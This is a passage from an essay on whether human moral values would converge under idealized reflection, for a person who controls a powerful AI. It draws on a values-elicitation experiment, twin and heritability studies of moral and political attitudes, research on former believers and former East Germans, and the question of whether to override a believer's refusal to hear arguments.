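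One interview shows what the process can leave out. A participant began by writing that abortion is murder. She told the chatbot that she had once thought she was pregnant and would have ended the pregnancy, but her faith had since matured and she had changed her mind. The chatbot summed up her value as helping people to follow their religious beliefs. She agreed, but only for Christians, because she thought encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would be encouraging a lie. The chatbot explained that the statement was about her own values and suggested that she judge it only for conversations with her. She accepted it, repeating "only with fellow Christians". Other participants later ranked her value below a more inclusive one about a person's own relationship with their faith and the importance of conscience.

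Her disagreement with a Muslim participant was real, and the process reached a result by setting it aside. She and the others may have agreed on how a chatbot should talk to a frightened girl, but that doesn't mean they agreed on whether abortion is wrong, or on what she would choose if she controlled the future. The statements also record what people consider, but not how much weight they give it. Two people could agree that it is wise to consider both the girl's freedom and the fetus and still reach opposite verdicts, as A and B did over the assisted-dying law.

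How the researchers chose which values to compare also made agreement more likely. The 85 values form 3,570 possible pairs, and the 100 links cover at most 3 percent of them. Many of the other pairs were barely related, but GPT-4 had also chosen in advance values that could plausibly be better and worse versions of the same thing. It then wrote the stories to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the results and that a convincing story might sway people.

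A stronger test would have the model write equally persuasive stories in the opposite direction, from curiosity to discipline, and check whether people accepted those too. The network contained only one small loop, meaning a chain of values in which each was judged wiser than the one before and the last led back to the first. This is some evidence that participants didn't accept just anything, because if they had, and the model had written stories in both directions, there should have been many loops.

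Participants who had been through the situation may also have influenced the others for good reasons. In 60 of the interviews about abortion, the participant mentioned having had or considered one. The most common value in those interviews, expressed in 22 percent of them, was about informed choice. It rose towards the top of the network as more people took part, although its rank by direct votes slipped slightly. The method ranks a value higher when people judge it wiser than other highly ranked values, so a value can rank highly even if few people would have named it themselves. This resembles what idealization is supposed to do, since people who lacked an experience came to recognise the wisdom of those who had it.

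Klingefjord and colleagues present their method partly as an alternative to coherent extrapolated volition, which they think leaves too much to an AI's guesses about people. They would rather record values that people can read and check. They also hope that a superintelligent AI could extend the network by proposing new values and links, which people could then judge as the participants judged the stories. Someone could then approve every step from their present values to ones they would now find strange. But the researchers only tested whether people endorse values one step from their own, and a person could approve each of a hundred small steps and still be led astray, for the same reason that the order of arguments matters.

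The experiment took a median of 15 minutes and involved only Americans, and Klingefjord and colleagues don't know whether it would work as well across very different cultures. They also expect that some disputes are just about who wins and have no balancing value. A controller deciding whose family, nation or faith should prosper would face such disputes.

*OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's account of its own trial, reports that 71 percent of participants said the process had clarified their thinking, and 75 percent said they had gained substantial respect for people across the political divide. This respect might help people with different values bargain, whether or not their values got any closer.

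Later projects have concentrated on using people's values to train AI systems. Klingefjord's *Wise AI*, a proposal that raised $5,550, described the next step as generating artificial data to train an openly available model. The longer-term aim was a model that reasons about morality better than people do, in a way that people can still check. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) released data that pair contested questions with explicit criteria for judging an AI's answers, so that researchers can see why a crowd preferred one answer to another. Scores based on these criteria predicted how people ranked answers that the method had not used. This approach describes people's present values more exactly. To measure convergence, researchers would have to describe the same people's values before and after a long period of reflection, and check whether those values had become more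 alike.

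## Personality and inherited differences in moral outlook

Professional philosophers know one another's arguments and are still divided almost evenly over ethical theory. Temperament may be one reason. If some people are by nature more generous, suspicious or respectful of authority than others, they may go on caring about different things however long they reflect. In the earlier models of reflection, they would have different resting points.

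Differences in temperament could keep one person's idealized values from matching humanity's only if they were large, lasted for years, and affected what people care about for its own sake. Psychologists and economists have good evidence that the differences are large, and some evidence that they last and are partly inherited. They know much less about whether the differences lie in people's basic concerns or in their beliefs.

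### How much people differ within one country

Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, measured six traits in 80,000 people from 76 countries with about 90 percent of the world's population. To measure altruism, they asked people how willing they were to give to good causes without expecting anything in return, and how much they would donate if they unexpectedly received 1,000 euros. To measure patience, they asked people to choose between money today and a larger sum in a year. They chose the questions that best predicted what people did in experiments with real money.

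They then calculated how much of the variation in each trait lay between countries. The rest lay between people in the same country.

| Trait | Share of variation between countries |
|---|---|
| Patience | 13.5% |
| Altruism | 12.3% |
| Returning favors | 12.0% |
| Willingness to take risks | 9.0% |
| Trust in other people's intentions | 8.2% |
| Taking revenge and punishing unfairness | 7.0% |

These shares mean that a controller from your own country would probably differ from you almost as much as one from anywhere else. The typical gap between two people is proportional to the square root of the variance in their group, so for altruism, the typical gap between two people from the same country is √(1 − 0.123), or about 94 percent, of the gap between two people picked from the whole world.

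Part of the variation within countries is noise, because people answer the same question differently on different days. Falk and colleagues considered a very pessimistic case in which a person's answers on two occasions correlate at only 0.33. The share of true variation that lies between countries would then be about three times the measured share, or 37 percent for altruism. Correlations of 0.5 to 0.6 are more typical for such questions and would put the share at about 22 percent. The typical gap between two people from the same country would then still be 88 percent of the gap between two people from anywhere in the world.

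Other easily observed characteristics don't predict altruism well either. Women were only a tenth of a standard deviation more altruistic than men, and altruism had no significant relationship with age. Country, sex, age and self-rated skill at maths together accounted for about 13 percent of the variation in altruism, hardly more than country alone.

Altruism and vengefulness also seem to be separate traits. Countries with more altruistic people also had more people who returned favors, but were no more or less vengeful on average. In almost every country, people who rated themselves good at maths were more altruistic and also more willing to take revenge and punish unfairness. This is weak evidence that better reasoning may not make people gentler. But the maths rating was only a self-assessment on an 11-point scale, and people who rate themselves highly on everything would produce the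 same pattern.

People whose answers were more altruistic were more likely to donate, volunteer and help strangers in almost every country, so the answers reflect real differences in behavior. But they describe generosity when giving money away leaves a person with less. Someone who controlled a decisively powerful AI could help everyone while giving up almost nothing, so how generous he was might matter much less for whether other people's lives were tolerable. It could still affect what he did with the remaining resources.

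### How long the differences last

Attitudes change slowly. *The temporal stability of in-group favoritism is mostly attributable to genetic factors* (Lewis and Bates, 2017) cites American survey data on racial policy in which the correlation between people's earlier and later attitudes was 0.51 from 1956 to 1960 and 0.57 from 1972 to 1976. A correlation of 1 would mean that nobody's position relative to others had changed. Noise in the answers lowers such correlations, so the correlations between people's underlying attitudes were probably higher.

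Lewis and Bates studied favoritism towards one's own group and, as their title indicates, attribute most of its stability to genes. Favoritism matters for a controller because two people equally loyal to different groups will fail the ranking test.

Stability doesn't show that an attitude is a basic concern. People who live in the same town, read the same newspapers and keep the same friends for years may hold a mistaken belief for as long as a deep conviction.

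### How a twin comparison works

Twin studies estimate how much of the variation in a trait is associated with genetic differences. Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike in a trait than fraternal twins, genes may be the reason.

In the simplest version of the calculation, the variation has three sources. G is the share that goes with genetic differences, which is the trait's heritability. C is the share that comes from whatever makes children in one family alike, such as their parents' teaching. E is everything else, including noise in the answers. The correlations between twins should then be:

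identical twins: G + C

fraternal twins: ½G + C

Subtracting one from the other leaves ½G, so heritability is twice the difference between the two correlations.

Conservatism makes a good example. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism*, which reviews earlier research, gives correlations between Australian identical twins of 0.60 for men and 0.64 for women. Take 0.62 as the middle, and suppose that the correlation for fraternal twins is 0.38. Then:

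G = 2 × (0.62 − 0.38) = 0.48

C = 0.62 − 0.48 = 0.14

E = 1 − 0.62 = 0.38

Genetic differences would account for 48 percent of the variation in conservatism, shared family environment for 14 percent, and everything else for 38 percent.

This calculation assumes that even if people treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, the treatment doesn't make them more alike in the trait being studied. According to Felson (2014), identical twins do experience more similar environments, but researchers have found little evidence that this makes them more similar in the traits under study. Critics reply that researchers have measured the similarity of twins' environments badly. The assumption matters because the calculation doubles any error in the difference between the two correlations. If similar treatment had added only 0.05 to the correlation between the identical twins in the example,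 the true heritability would be 0.38 instead of 0.48.

Another common error has the opposite effect, making the heritability estimate too low. People tend to marry others with similar politics, which makes fraternal twins genetically more alike than the calculation assumes. If the twins shared 60 percent of the relevant genes instead of half, the same two correlations would imply a heritability of 0.60.

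### Estimates for political attitudes

Adding other relatives to twin data can change heritability estimates considerably. A critical essay, *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear*, describes IQ data in which comparing twins alone gave a heritability of 0.56. When researchers included parents, adopted children and spouses, the estimate fell to 0.33, and parents' cultural influence accounted for another 0.27. The estimate fell partly because identical twins had more similar family environments than fraternal twins did.

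Critics had made the same complaint about estimates for political attitudes. To address it, *Not by Twins Alone*, by Hatemi, Hibbing and colleagues, included the twins' parents and ordinary siblings and corrected for noise in the answers. Other studies that went beyond ordinary twin pairs still found substantial heritability. According to *Genes, Culture and Conservatism*, a study of twins and their relatives in Virginia put the heritability of conservatism at 0.65 for men and 0.45 for women, and a study of twins who grew up apart put it at 0.56. Twins who grew up apart can't owe their similarity to being treated alike at home. *Political Attitude and Fertility* reports heritabilities of 0.30 to 0.64 from twin studies of various political attitudes in different cultures.

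Genes probably account for a third to a half or more of the differences in how conservative people are, but not at every age. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* describes a study in which the correlations gave no sign of genetic influence before age 20. After that age, identical twins became clearly more alike than fraternal twins, perhaps because the twins had left home and begun to choose their own friends, jobs and reading.

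### The dispute over moral foundations

Political attitudes mix beliefs with values, so researchers have also looked for inherited differences in moral concerns. According to moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt helped develop, people's moral judgments grow out of a few innate concerns: care for those who might be harmed, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and sanctity. Haidt analyzed a sample of 28,596 people, mostly Americans, and found that conservatives scored higher on loyalty, authority and sanctity, while liberals scored higher on care and fairness.

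In *Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations*, Smith, Alford and colleagues tested three predictions of moral foundations theory. If the foundations are innate and underlie politics, people's scores on them should be stable, changes in their scores should lead to changes in their politics, and the scores should be at least partly heritable. The researchers surveyed Australian twins in about 2008 and again in about 2010. The twins' scores changed substantially, the changes did little to explain shifts in their politics, and the researchers found little evidence of heritability.

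In *Are moral foundations heritable?*, Haidt praised the design but objected to the first questionnaire. It had only two questions for each foundation, and his own team had dropped three of the ten because they worked badly. It also asked people how relevant various considerations were to their judgments, instead of asking for the judgments. Some people rate every consideration as highly relevant, which makes them look alike even if their judgments differ.

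Haidt used his own data to check the reliability of these short scales. Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the answers to several questions about one thing agree. It averaged 0.53 for the two-question scales, 0.71 for the four-question scales the researchers used the second time, and 0.74 for the standard six-question scales.

Low reliability can hide both stability and heritability. Even if nobody's moral concerns had changed between the two surveys, the correlation between scores with reliabilities of 0.53 and 0.71 would be only about √(0.53 × 0.71), or 0.61. And if the true heritability of a concern were 0.40, a scale with a reliability of 0.53 would give an estimate of about 0.21, because measurement noise adds variation unrelated to genes. A study would need many more twins to distinguish 0.21 from zero than to distinguish 0.40 from zero.

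Smith and colleagues had defended the two-question scales by showing that their scores correlated with those from the four-question version at between 0.73 and 0.88. But the longer version contained the same two questions. Haidt generated four columns of random digits and found that the average of two columns correlated with the average of all four at 0.74. Random answers could therefore produce a correlation at the bottom of Smith's range, but 0.88 is well above what they would give, so at least one of the short scales was probably measuring something.

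Haidt has a stake in the theory, but later results support his view that the earlier measure was too weak. Zakharin and Bates (2022) ran two twin studies with 2,020 people in total, and the first found significant heritability for two broad moral factors. One combines care and fairness, the concerns that protect individuals, and the other combines the concerns that bind groups together. Their statistical method estimates the heritability of a hidden trait inferred from several scores. A careless answer to one question is usually unrelated to the other answers, so most of the noise drops out. The method could also pick up a general habit of giving high ratings, which Haidt had warned about and which could itself be heritable.

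Smith and Hatemi (2020), in *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?*, gave twins moral dilemmas instead of a moral foundations questionnaire, and this time the answers did show significant heritability. Together, the studies make it likely that moral outlooks are partly inherited, as most measured aspects of personality are. They don't settle whether the five foundations are the right way to divide moral concerns, and Zakharin and Bates found support for inherited broad groupings rather than for five genetically separate foundations.

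### From temperament to moral theory

People may also inherit a leaning towards particular moral theories. PsyPost's *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking* describes research by Timothy Bates on two parts of utilitarianism. These are impartial beneficence, the idea that everyone's welfare counts equally, including strangers', and instrumental harm, a willingness to hurt some people to help a greater number. Bates traces these moral views to heritable motivations.

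A controller could be high on one and low on the other. Someone who accepted both might push the man off the footbridge and also use a galaxy's resources to help strangers, while someone who accepted only instrumental harm might sacrifice strangers for a cause he cared about. Bates also worked on the studies of in-group favoritism and moral foundations, so these results are less independent than results from three separate teams would be.

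Similar moral behavior can also have different motives. *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations* presents a twin study that set out to separate people who are principled about justice from people who are opportunistic about it. Both may complain loudly about unfair treatment, and their public moral statements could look almost the same until they are given control of an AI. A principled person would then still object to injustice that benefited him, while an opportunist might stop.

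Researchers disagree about how temperament leads to political views. Lewis (2011), in *Origins and structure of social and political attitudes*, argues that personality affects politics mostly indirectly, through moral values. For example, a compassionate person would come to care more about protecting the weak, and then support policies that seem to do so. Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith (2019), in *Ideology Justifies Morality*, argue instead that ideology predicts moral foundations. They think people adopt a political outlook partly because of inherited, emotional dispositions, and that their moral judgments follow from it, including some that have little to do with politics.

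If Lewis is right, correcting someone's beliefs about a policy would leave the moral value behind it untouched. If Hatemi and his colleagues are right, some apparent moral convictions may be justifications for a side the person has already joined. On reflection, the person might recognize these justifications and drop them, but the disposition that drew the person to that side could remain and lead to new ones. Either way, the research suggests that temperament has some influence on moral outlook that doesn't depend on which arguments people have heard.

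Kleppesto, Czajkowski and colleagues (2024) report in *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems* that people's style of forming close relationships and their political personality are separate, but that both share genetic influences with altruism and trust. Inherited differences in politics may therefore partly be differences in how much people care about others or trust them.

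### Why evolution has not removed the differences

Natural selection tends to reduce inherited variation, because the version of a gene that leaves more descendants spreads until nearly everyone has it. Inherited differences in temperament therefore need an explanation. *Political Attitude and Fertility* argues that if political attitudes have a genetic basis, selection must have favored them directly, favored another trait inherited with them, or both.

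Some inherited differences may last because they never had much effect on how many children people raised. Others may last because new harmful mutations arise about as fast as selection removes them, which plausibly explains inherited differences in health. Temperament may be a case of balancing selection, where no single version is best everywhere. A trusting person does well among honest neighbors and badly among cheats. If honesty varies from place to place, or from one generation to the next, neither trust nor suspicion spreads to everyone.

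A person can't decide whether to keep a temperament just by learning its evolutionary history. A vengeful man might decide that his anger is only a device that once protected his ancestors' cattle, but a forgiving man's mildness has the same kind of history. If an evolutionary origin is a reason to distrust a feeling, it applies to both men. Harmful mutations don't provide a better reason. A man could learn that a mutation had made him unusually indifferent to children, and that the indifference had left his ancestors with fewer descendants. His indifference would be a failure by the standard of reproduction, but he may have no wish to meet that standard.

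### Why heritability does not show what would survive reflection

Heritability measures how much of the variation in a trait within one population, under its present conditions, is associated with genetic differences. A highly heritable trait can therefore still change, and heritability itself can vary with conditions. The heritability of conservatism, for example, seems to be near zero in adolescence and large in adulthood, after most people have left home. A simulated reflection lasting a million years would change conditions far more than leaving home does, so present estimates may not apply to it.

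Poor eyesight is partly inherited but easy to correct. An inherited tendency to overestimate danger might likewise be corrected by accurate information. Reflection would not necessarily remove what people have learned, however. Someone might love their native language, or the landscape where they grew up, entirely because of where they were born, and no fact or argument would give them a reason to stop.

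Heritability is the proportion of variation that goes with genetic differences, while convergence depends on how much people differ in total. If reflection removed a much larger share of the variation that comes from other causes than of the variation that goes with genes, people's verdicts would move closer together even as the heritability of those verdicts rose.

| | Before reflection | After reflection |
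|---|---|---|
| Variance that goes with genetic differences | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Variance from everything else | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Total variance | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Heritability | 45% | 75% |

In this example, heritability rises from 45 to 75 percent while people's views move closer together. The typical gap between two people falls by 37 percent, because it depends on the square root of the total variance. Reflection makes temperament more important in the sense that inherited differences account for a larger share of the remaining disagreement, but heritability alone doesn't show that the disagreement has shrunk.

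### Whether temperament acts through beliefs or concerns

In the weighted model of a moral verdict, a person's temperament could change either what they believe a policy would do or how much weight they give to its effects. Trust is an example of the first, since Falk and colleagues call it at least partly a belief about other people's intentions. A suspicious person may oppose help for the poor because he expects most recipients to cheat. If he learned how many actually cheat, and accepted the figure, he might support the help as strongly as a trusting person would.

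Altruism looks more like a difference in how much weight people give to others' welfare. Two people can agree about how much good 1,000 euros would do for a charity, and one may still give 500 and the other 20. But Falk and colleagues' donation question doesn't separate differences in weights from differences in beliefs either, because some people give little only because they think charities waste money.

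An experiment could tell them apart. Researchers would measure people's temperaments, beliefs about a set of policies, and verdicts. They would then give a randomly chosen group accurate information and the best arguments on each side, in varying orders, and measure everyone's beliefs and verdicts again some months later. The important result would be how strongly temperament still predicted verdicts among people who now held the same beliefs.

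Suppose people one standard deviation more suspicious than average score 0.30 lower on a scale of support for anti-poverty programs. If the gap shrank to 0.05 once everyone agreed on the facts, five sixths of it would have come from differences in factual beliefs, and reflection could remove that part. If the gap shrank only to 0.25, most of it would have come from something else, probably how much people care about the poor. A controller's temperament would then probably still matter after reflection.

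The suspicious participants might read the same report on fraud and decide that the officials who wrote it were lying. Their verdicts would stay the same, but this wouldn't mean that they cared less about the poor. Their temperament would be affecting their standards for judging arguments, and whether an AI should correct them would depend on whose standards it used. So the researchers would have to check that people's beliefs had converged before drawing any conclusion about their concerns.

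An easier version of the experiment compares ethicists with people who have never studied ethics. If temperament predicts both groups' answers equally well, years of argument have not removed its influence. A weaker link among ethicists would be more encouraging, but it might only reflect who chooses to study ethics, as with the specialists in the survey of philosophers. Testing the same students before and after several years of study would avoid that problem.

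Comparing pairs of identical twins with pairs of unrelated people would provide further evidence. If accurate information made both kinds of pairs agree much more, their earlier disagreements came mainly from mistakes. If it brought only the twins closer together, correcting the mistakes would have revealed inherited differences in what people care about.

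## Religious and ideological commitments

Temperament affects how people weigh what they care about, but people also adopt whole moral outlooks from a church, a party or a country. A religion or an ideology usually combines factual claims, such as that God forbade something or that private ownership makes workers poor, with loyalty to a community. Many also have rules about which arguments a good member should listen to. Reflection can correct the claims, but it may not change the loyalty, and the rules can stop a person from reflecting at all.

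### Settling whether God exists

Religious disagreements may be easier to resolve if a religious ethic depends on a few claims about God. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Yudkowsky discussed Bob and Sally, who disagree about abortion. He wrote that believing God's word determines what is right makes Bob's mind "malfunction in a highly general way". Correcting that one belief could remove many of Bob's rules, and with them much of his disagreement with Sally.

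Yudkowsky assumed that knowledge would destroy Bob's belief, but the argument also works in reverse. If God exists and has forbidden abortion, an AI that knew this would tell Sally, and she would have a reason to change her mind.

The two directions are not quite symmetrical, as the weighted model shows. Suppose someone proposes filling a galaxy with happy people who live in computers. Ruth believes that God has forbidden making such minds, and Ivan doesn't believe in God. Ruth gives obeying God a weight of 0.5 and people's happiness a weight of 0.5. Ivan would give obedience 0.1 and happiness 0.9, though he has never had to think about obedience. The plan would do +0.8 for happiness, and breaking a real command would count as −1. Their verdicts once they know the truth are:

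no command: Ruth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = +0.40, Ivan 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = +0.72

a real command: Ruth 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.10, Ivan 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 0.8 = +0.62

If there is no command, Ruth changes sides and both support the plan. If there is one, Ivan learns of it but still supports the plan because he cares little about obedience, which made no difference while he thought there was nobody to obey. A believer might answer that nobody could truly know God and stay indifferent, applying an internalist view of belief and motivation to religion. Unless some such view is right, settling the facts about God would bring believers and unbelievers together more reliably if the unbelievers were right.

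Even then, the model assumes that Ruth's objection disappears along with her belief. After a lifetime of thinking machine minds are wrong, she might still dislike them for their own sake.

### What people keep after leaving a religion

If religious values depended only on religious beliefs, people who had left a religion should resemble people who had never belonged to one. Daryl Van Tongeren and colleagues found in *Religious residue* (2021) that, in many respects, people who had left fell between those who had never belonged and current believers.

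*People who have lost their religion show “residues” of religious past* (Young, 2020) describes three studies. The first surveyed about 3,000 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong, 21 percent of whom had left a religion. In each country, religious people rated themselves most helpful, and people who had never been religious rated themselves least helpful. In the second study, 1,626 people could donate part of their payment to Save the Children. Religious people gave the most, and former believers gave more than people who had never believed.

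The third study used annual surveys of New Zealand voters from 2009 to 2017. People who gave up their religion were much more likely to go on volunteering than to stop. But most habits last from one year to the next, so a better test would be whether believers who kept their faith stopped volunteering less often. Young objects that the researchers in the first two studies asked people about their religion at the start, which may have reminded current and former believers that they were supposed to be generous. Van Tongeren thinks this is unlikely because participants answered so many other questions.

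Later studies measured moral concerns and values more directly. *Religious Identity and Morality* (2021) reports three studies of the moral foundations, the last of which surveyed 2,071 adolescents and young adults four times. In *'Residue effect'*, Gayman (2021) describes research by the sociologist Philip Schwadel and colleagues on broader values in young Americans. *Religious Dones Become More Politically Liberal After Leaving Religion* (2025) covers the politics of 11,017 people in three countries. The Conversation's *Faith still shapes morals and values*, in which some of these researchers summarize their work, adds details on fairness and benevolence.

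| What researchers measured | Where people who had left a religion stood |
|---|---|
| Care, loyalty, authority, purity | Between religious people and those who were never religious |
| Fairness | About level with religious people |
| Security, conformity, tradition | Between the two groups |
| Benevolence | Not clearly different from people who were never religious |
| Self-direction, pleasure, achievement | Higher than people who were never religious |
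| Political views | More liberal than religious people and, with the adult samples pooled, than people who were never religious |

Former believers keep some of their respect for tradition, but their politics end up further from believers' politics than those of people who never believed. Schwadel and colleagues guess that former believers value pleasure and ambition more because their religion used to restrict them. So two people who agree that there is no God can still want different things because one of them used to believe.

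Religion's influence on former believers seems to fade. According to The Conversation, the longer ago people left their religion, the more their values resemble those of the never-religious, and the effect is strongest among former evangelical Protestants. If half of the influence disappeared every ten years, only about a thousandth would be left after a century, and a simulated reflection could last far longer than that. But it may fade because former believers make secular friends and come to think as they do, rather than because they find better arguments. Whether a simulated Ruth lost her old attitudes might then depend on the people the AI surrounded her with.

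Not every study finds that people keep religious values after leaving religion. *Morality, Spirituality, and Residual Religion* (2026), a poster on a survey of 1,304 American adults, reports no significant differences between religious, formerly religious and never-religious people in how much they value cooperation, including duties to family and deference to superiors. However, only 20 percent of those who had left religion said they had ever been deeply committed, so many may have had fewer religious values to keep.

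If a person's former religion still influences their values, an AI would have to decide what to do with that influence. Yudkowsky treated the leftover influence of Bob's Christian upbringing as an error because Bob rejects it. By the same rule, a woman who is glad that her old church made her generous would keep the generosity. Two people with the same leftover influence could therefore have different idealized values if only one of them rejects it.

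### Why leaving differs from being corrected

People who leave a religion haven't necessarily concluded that its claims are false. Bielefeld University's *The Bielefeld-Based Cross-Cultural Study on Deconversion* summarizes a project in which Heinz Streib's team compared 129 people who had left a religious group in Germany or the United States with 1,067 members of such groups. About 66 percent of the American leavers and 59 percent of the German ones joined no new organization. Of those, 36 percent of the Americans and 59 percent of the Germans wanted to live without religion, which works out to about 24 percent of all the American leavers and 35 percent of all the German ones. Most of the other leavers practiced in private, explored other beliefs or joined another group. Some left a mainstream church for a stricter one because the mainstream one hadn't given them enough structure.

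Americans without a religion also give reasons for not having one that have little to do with evidence. In a May 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 78 percent said that being able to be moral without religion was an extremely or very important reason, compared with 64 percent who said the same of their doubts about religious teachings.

People who left their religion were also different to begin with. Chen and Streib's *Characteristics, predictors and outcomes of religious deconversion* used data from 4,451 people, 502 of whom had answered questions on average eight years before and eight years after reporting whether they had left the religion they grew up in. Those who left had been less convinced of their religion's texts and teachings years earlier. They were also more open to new experience, less outgoing and less satisfied with their relationships. Some former believers may therefore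 fall between the other groups because they were never typical believers. In the abstract they submitted to the journal, but not in the published one, Chen and Streib wrote that signs of a residue seemed to give way to a drift towards religion not mattering at all.

Research on Americans who believe in God but have no religious affiliation gives the hopeful case some support. According to Gayman (2026), in *New research shows God-believing ‘nones’ align closely with religious Americans*, Schwadel found that they are far more likely than other unaffiliated people to share the policy preferences of religious Americans. Belief seems to matter apart from affiliation, as we would expect if religious claims support the ethic. But the same upbringing could have produced both the belief and the preferences.

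### Former East Germans and the state

Unlike people who stay in or leave a church, most Germans did not choose which side of the border they would live on after 1945. Alesina and Fuchs Schuendeln (2005), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, used the division to study how a political system affects what people want from government. After reunification in 1990, East Germans favored redistribution and state intervention more than West Germans did, even after accounting for what each group stood to gain. The difference was largest among older people, who had lived under communism longest. NBER's summary, *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, mentions indoctrination as a possible cause, since schools taught the virtues of communism.

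Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that, at a steady pace, the gap would close in one to two generations, or about 20 to 40 years. They attributed about a third of the narrowing to older people dying and younger ones growing up, and the rest to individuals changing their minds. Only the changes of mind resemble reflection, because generational turnover can shift the average view without anyone reconsidering theirs.

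In 2017, 27 years after reunification, East Germans still wanted more redistribution than West Germans, and the gap was closing more slowly than before. Among people born in the 1990s, those with at least one East German parent were more likely to think the state should provide financial security for families, though they had never lived under communism.

A slowdown like this could mean that the two groups will never fully agree, but it doesn't have to. Suppose the gap starts at 1 and falls to 0.7 after ten years. The three predictions for later years are:

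| How the gap closes | After 27 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| By the same amount every year | 0.19 | 0 |
| By the same proportion every year, towards one resting point | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| By the same proportion every year, towards resting points 0.3 apart | 0.45 | 0.30 |

After 27 years, only precise surveys could distinguish people who will eventually agree from people who won't. The difference becomes obvious only after about a century, when everyone who lived in the divided country will be dead.

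East Germans' movement towards the West German view doesn't mean that they were mistaken. West Germans had also grown up under a particular system, and after 1990 everyone lived under it. If the whole country had become communist instead, West Germans might have moved towards the East German view. The surveys also can't separate beliefs from concerns. One East German might want a larger state because she thinks it works better, and another because he thinks a decent society looks after its members whatever it costs.

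### When the commitment controls the reflection

Former believers and East Germans changed at least partly because they met new people and ideas. A controller could prevent such change by letting his AI question everything except some favored premise. In the earlier models, a protected premise works like a resting point that no argument can move. One example in MacAskill and Moorhouse's Forethought essay is environmentalism. An environmentalist who took the value of untouched nature as given could reflect for a million years on how to protect forests on other planets without ever asking whether a forest matters if nobody sees it.

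People with similar kinds of values can remain divided if they refuse to question certain premises. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that Annie and Bob both care most about worship but worship different deities, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie could probably find a future that suits both her and Claudia, but nobody can worship Annie's deity and Bob's in the same act. If Annie controlled the AI and had ruled out any doubt about her deity, Bob might do worse than Claudia, even though his values are more like Annie's.

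A controller could also protect a premise unintentionally by picking the AI adviser that seemed most sensible to him. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the possibility of ideas so contagious that almost anyone who considers them adopts them, and that then discourage any further change.

Some beliefs give people a reason not to examine them. *The Experience of Deconversion Among Polish Catholic Adolescents* describes teenagers who feared divine punishment when they began to lose their faith, including one who was terrified that leaving meant going to hell. For anyone who believes this, refusing to listen to doubts is prudent, because a mistake could send them to hell forever. But they can't find out whether the danger is real without considering the doubts they think are dangerous.

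Finally, people might hear what their reflective selves recommend and reject it. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of buying a birthday present for your partner. After years of ethical reflection, you might be unable to justify putting your partner's interests above a stranger's, and want to spend the money differently. Most of us would still buy the present, even knowing this. They suspect that most people today would be confused by the idea of reflecting on what is good, expect it not to change their views, or see their idealized self as an alien creature they would rather not become. They offer no survey to support this, but it fits how rarely people ask to have their basic values examined.

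### Whether to override a refusal

Suppose Ruth's religion tells her not to consider arguments against its teachings, including the command about machine minds. An AI working out her idealized values could honor the refusal or override it. Her verdicts on filling the galaxy would be:

| What the AI does with the refusal | If there is no command | If there is a command |
|---|---|---|
| Honors it | −0.10 | −0.10 |
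| Overrides it | +0.40 | −0.10 |

If the AI honors the refusal, Ruth opposes the plan whether or not there is a command. If it overrides the refusal and there is no command, she supports the plan and agrees with Ivan. So whether their idealized values converge depends on whether the refusal is honored, which someone decides before the reflection begins.

The argument for overriding is that idealized values are supposed to be informed. Yudkowsky's Fred would still have wanted the diamond even if he had covered his ears when someone tried to tell him which box held it. Ruth likewise wants to obey God, and an AI that keeps her from learning what God did or didn't command isn't helping her do that.

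A counterargument is that refusing the advice of one's reflective self can express something one cares about. For example, a man might buy his partner a present when his reflective self would advise giving the money to strangers. He does so because he loves his partner, not because he is mistaken about any fact, so an AI that gave the money away in his name would be replacing his values.

Knowing why Ruth refuses would help. If she fears hell, her refusal depends on a factual belief, and an AI that honors it may trap her in a mistake. If she refuses out of loyalty, she is more like a husband who won't read his wife's letters. Learning that they contain nothing bad wouldn't remove his reason for not reading them. Real refusals probably combine both motives, and Ruth might not be able to say how much each contributes. Yudkowsky noted that he and the economist Robin Hanson seemed to disagree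 about how far to trust Bob's account of his own morals, and the same question applies to Ruth's account of her refusal.

The AI could try to avoid the problem by examining the evidence itself and never telling Ruth. She would not hear the forbidden arguments, but the AI would be acting on the values of a Ruth who had heard them. She could reasonably complain that this version of her had broken her promise.

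Some people might be impossible to persuade even if they did listen. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Chappell imagined a man, Bob, who insists that abortion is wrong even though this contradicts other things he says, and whose mind only brain surgery could change. Chappell would still call Bob mistaken, and he asked Yudkowsky exactly which facts about Bob define Bob's morality. If Bob's morality is whatever he would conclude after hearing every argument, and he is stubborn enough, his idealized values are just his present ones. If the AI first corrects his stubbornness, it needs a standard for what counts as a correction, and that standard can't come from Bob.

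A controller who refuses to question a commitment would, like Caligula, have little reason to choose an idealization that overrides him. Overriding him therefore matters mainly when other people design the AI, or when we ask in theory whether humans share the same idealized values.

### The believer's objection

Ruth may also object to how the AI finds out whether there is a command. She thinks that people come to know God through scripture, prayer and life among believers, and that anyone who examines the evidence from outside will miss this knowledge. If an AI treats her scripture as one ancient document among many, she will say that it has already assumed an answer, and that what it calls her idealized values are an unbeliever's. Yudkowsky gives her some grounds for suspicion, because he counts Bob's faith as an error without examining whether it is true.

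A designer could answer that the AI could apply the standards Ruth herself uses when she chooses a medicine or doubts another religion's miracles, without assuming atheism. She doesn't accept a stranger's feeling of certainty as evidence for his god, so by her own standards, her feeling of certainty may not count as evidence for hers.

This is a serious challenge to Ruth, but she can reply that a witness to a crime doesn't have to give her own memory the same weight as the guesses of people who weren't there. If God really did reveal himself to Ruth's community, its members are like witnesses. Chappell answered Street's lottery comparison in much the same way. But members of other religions can give the same reply, and at most one of several contradictory revelations can be true.

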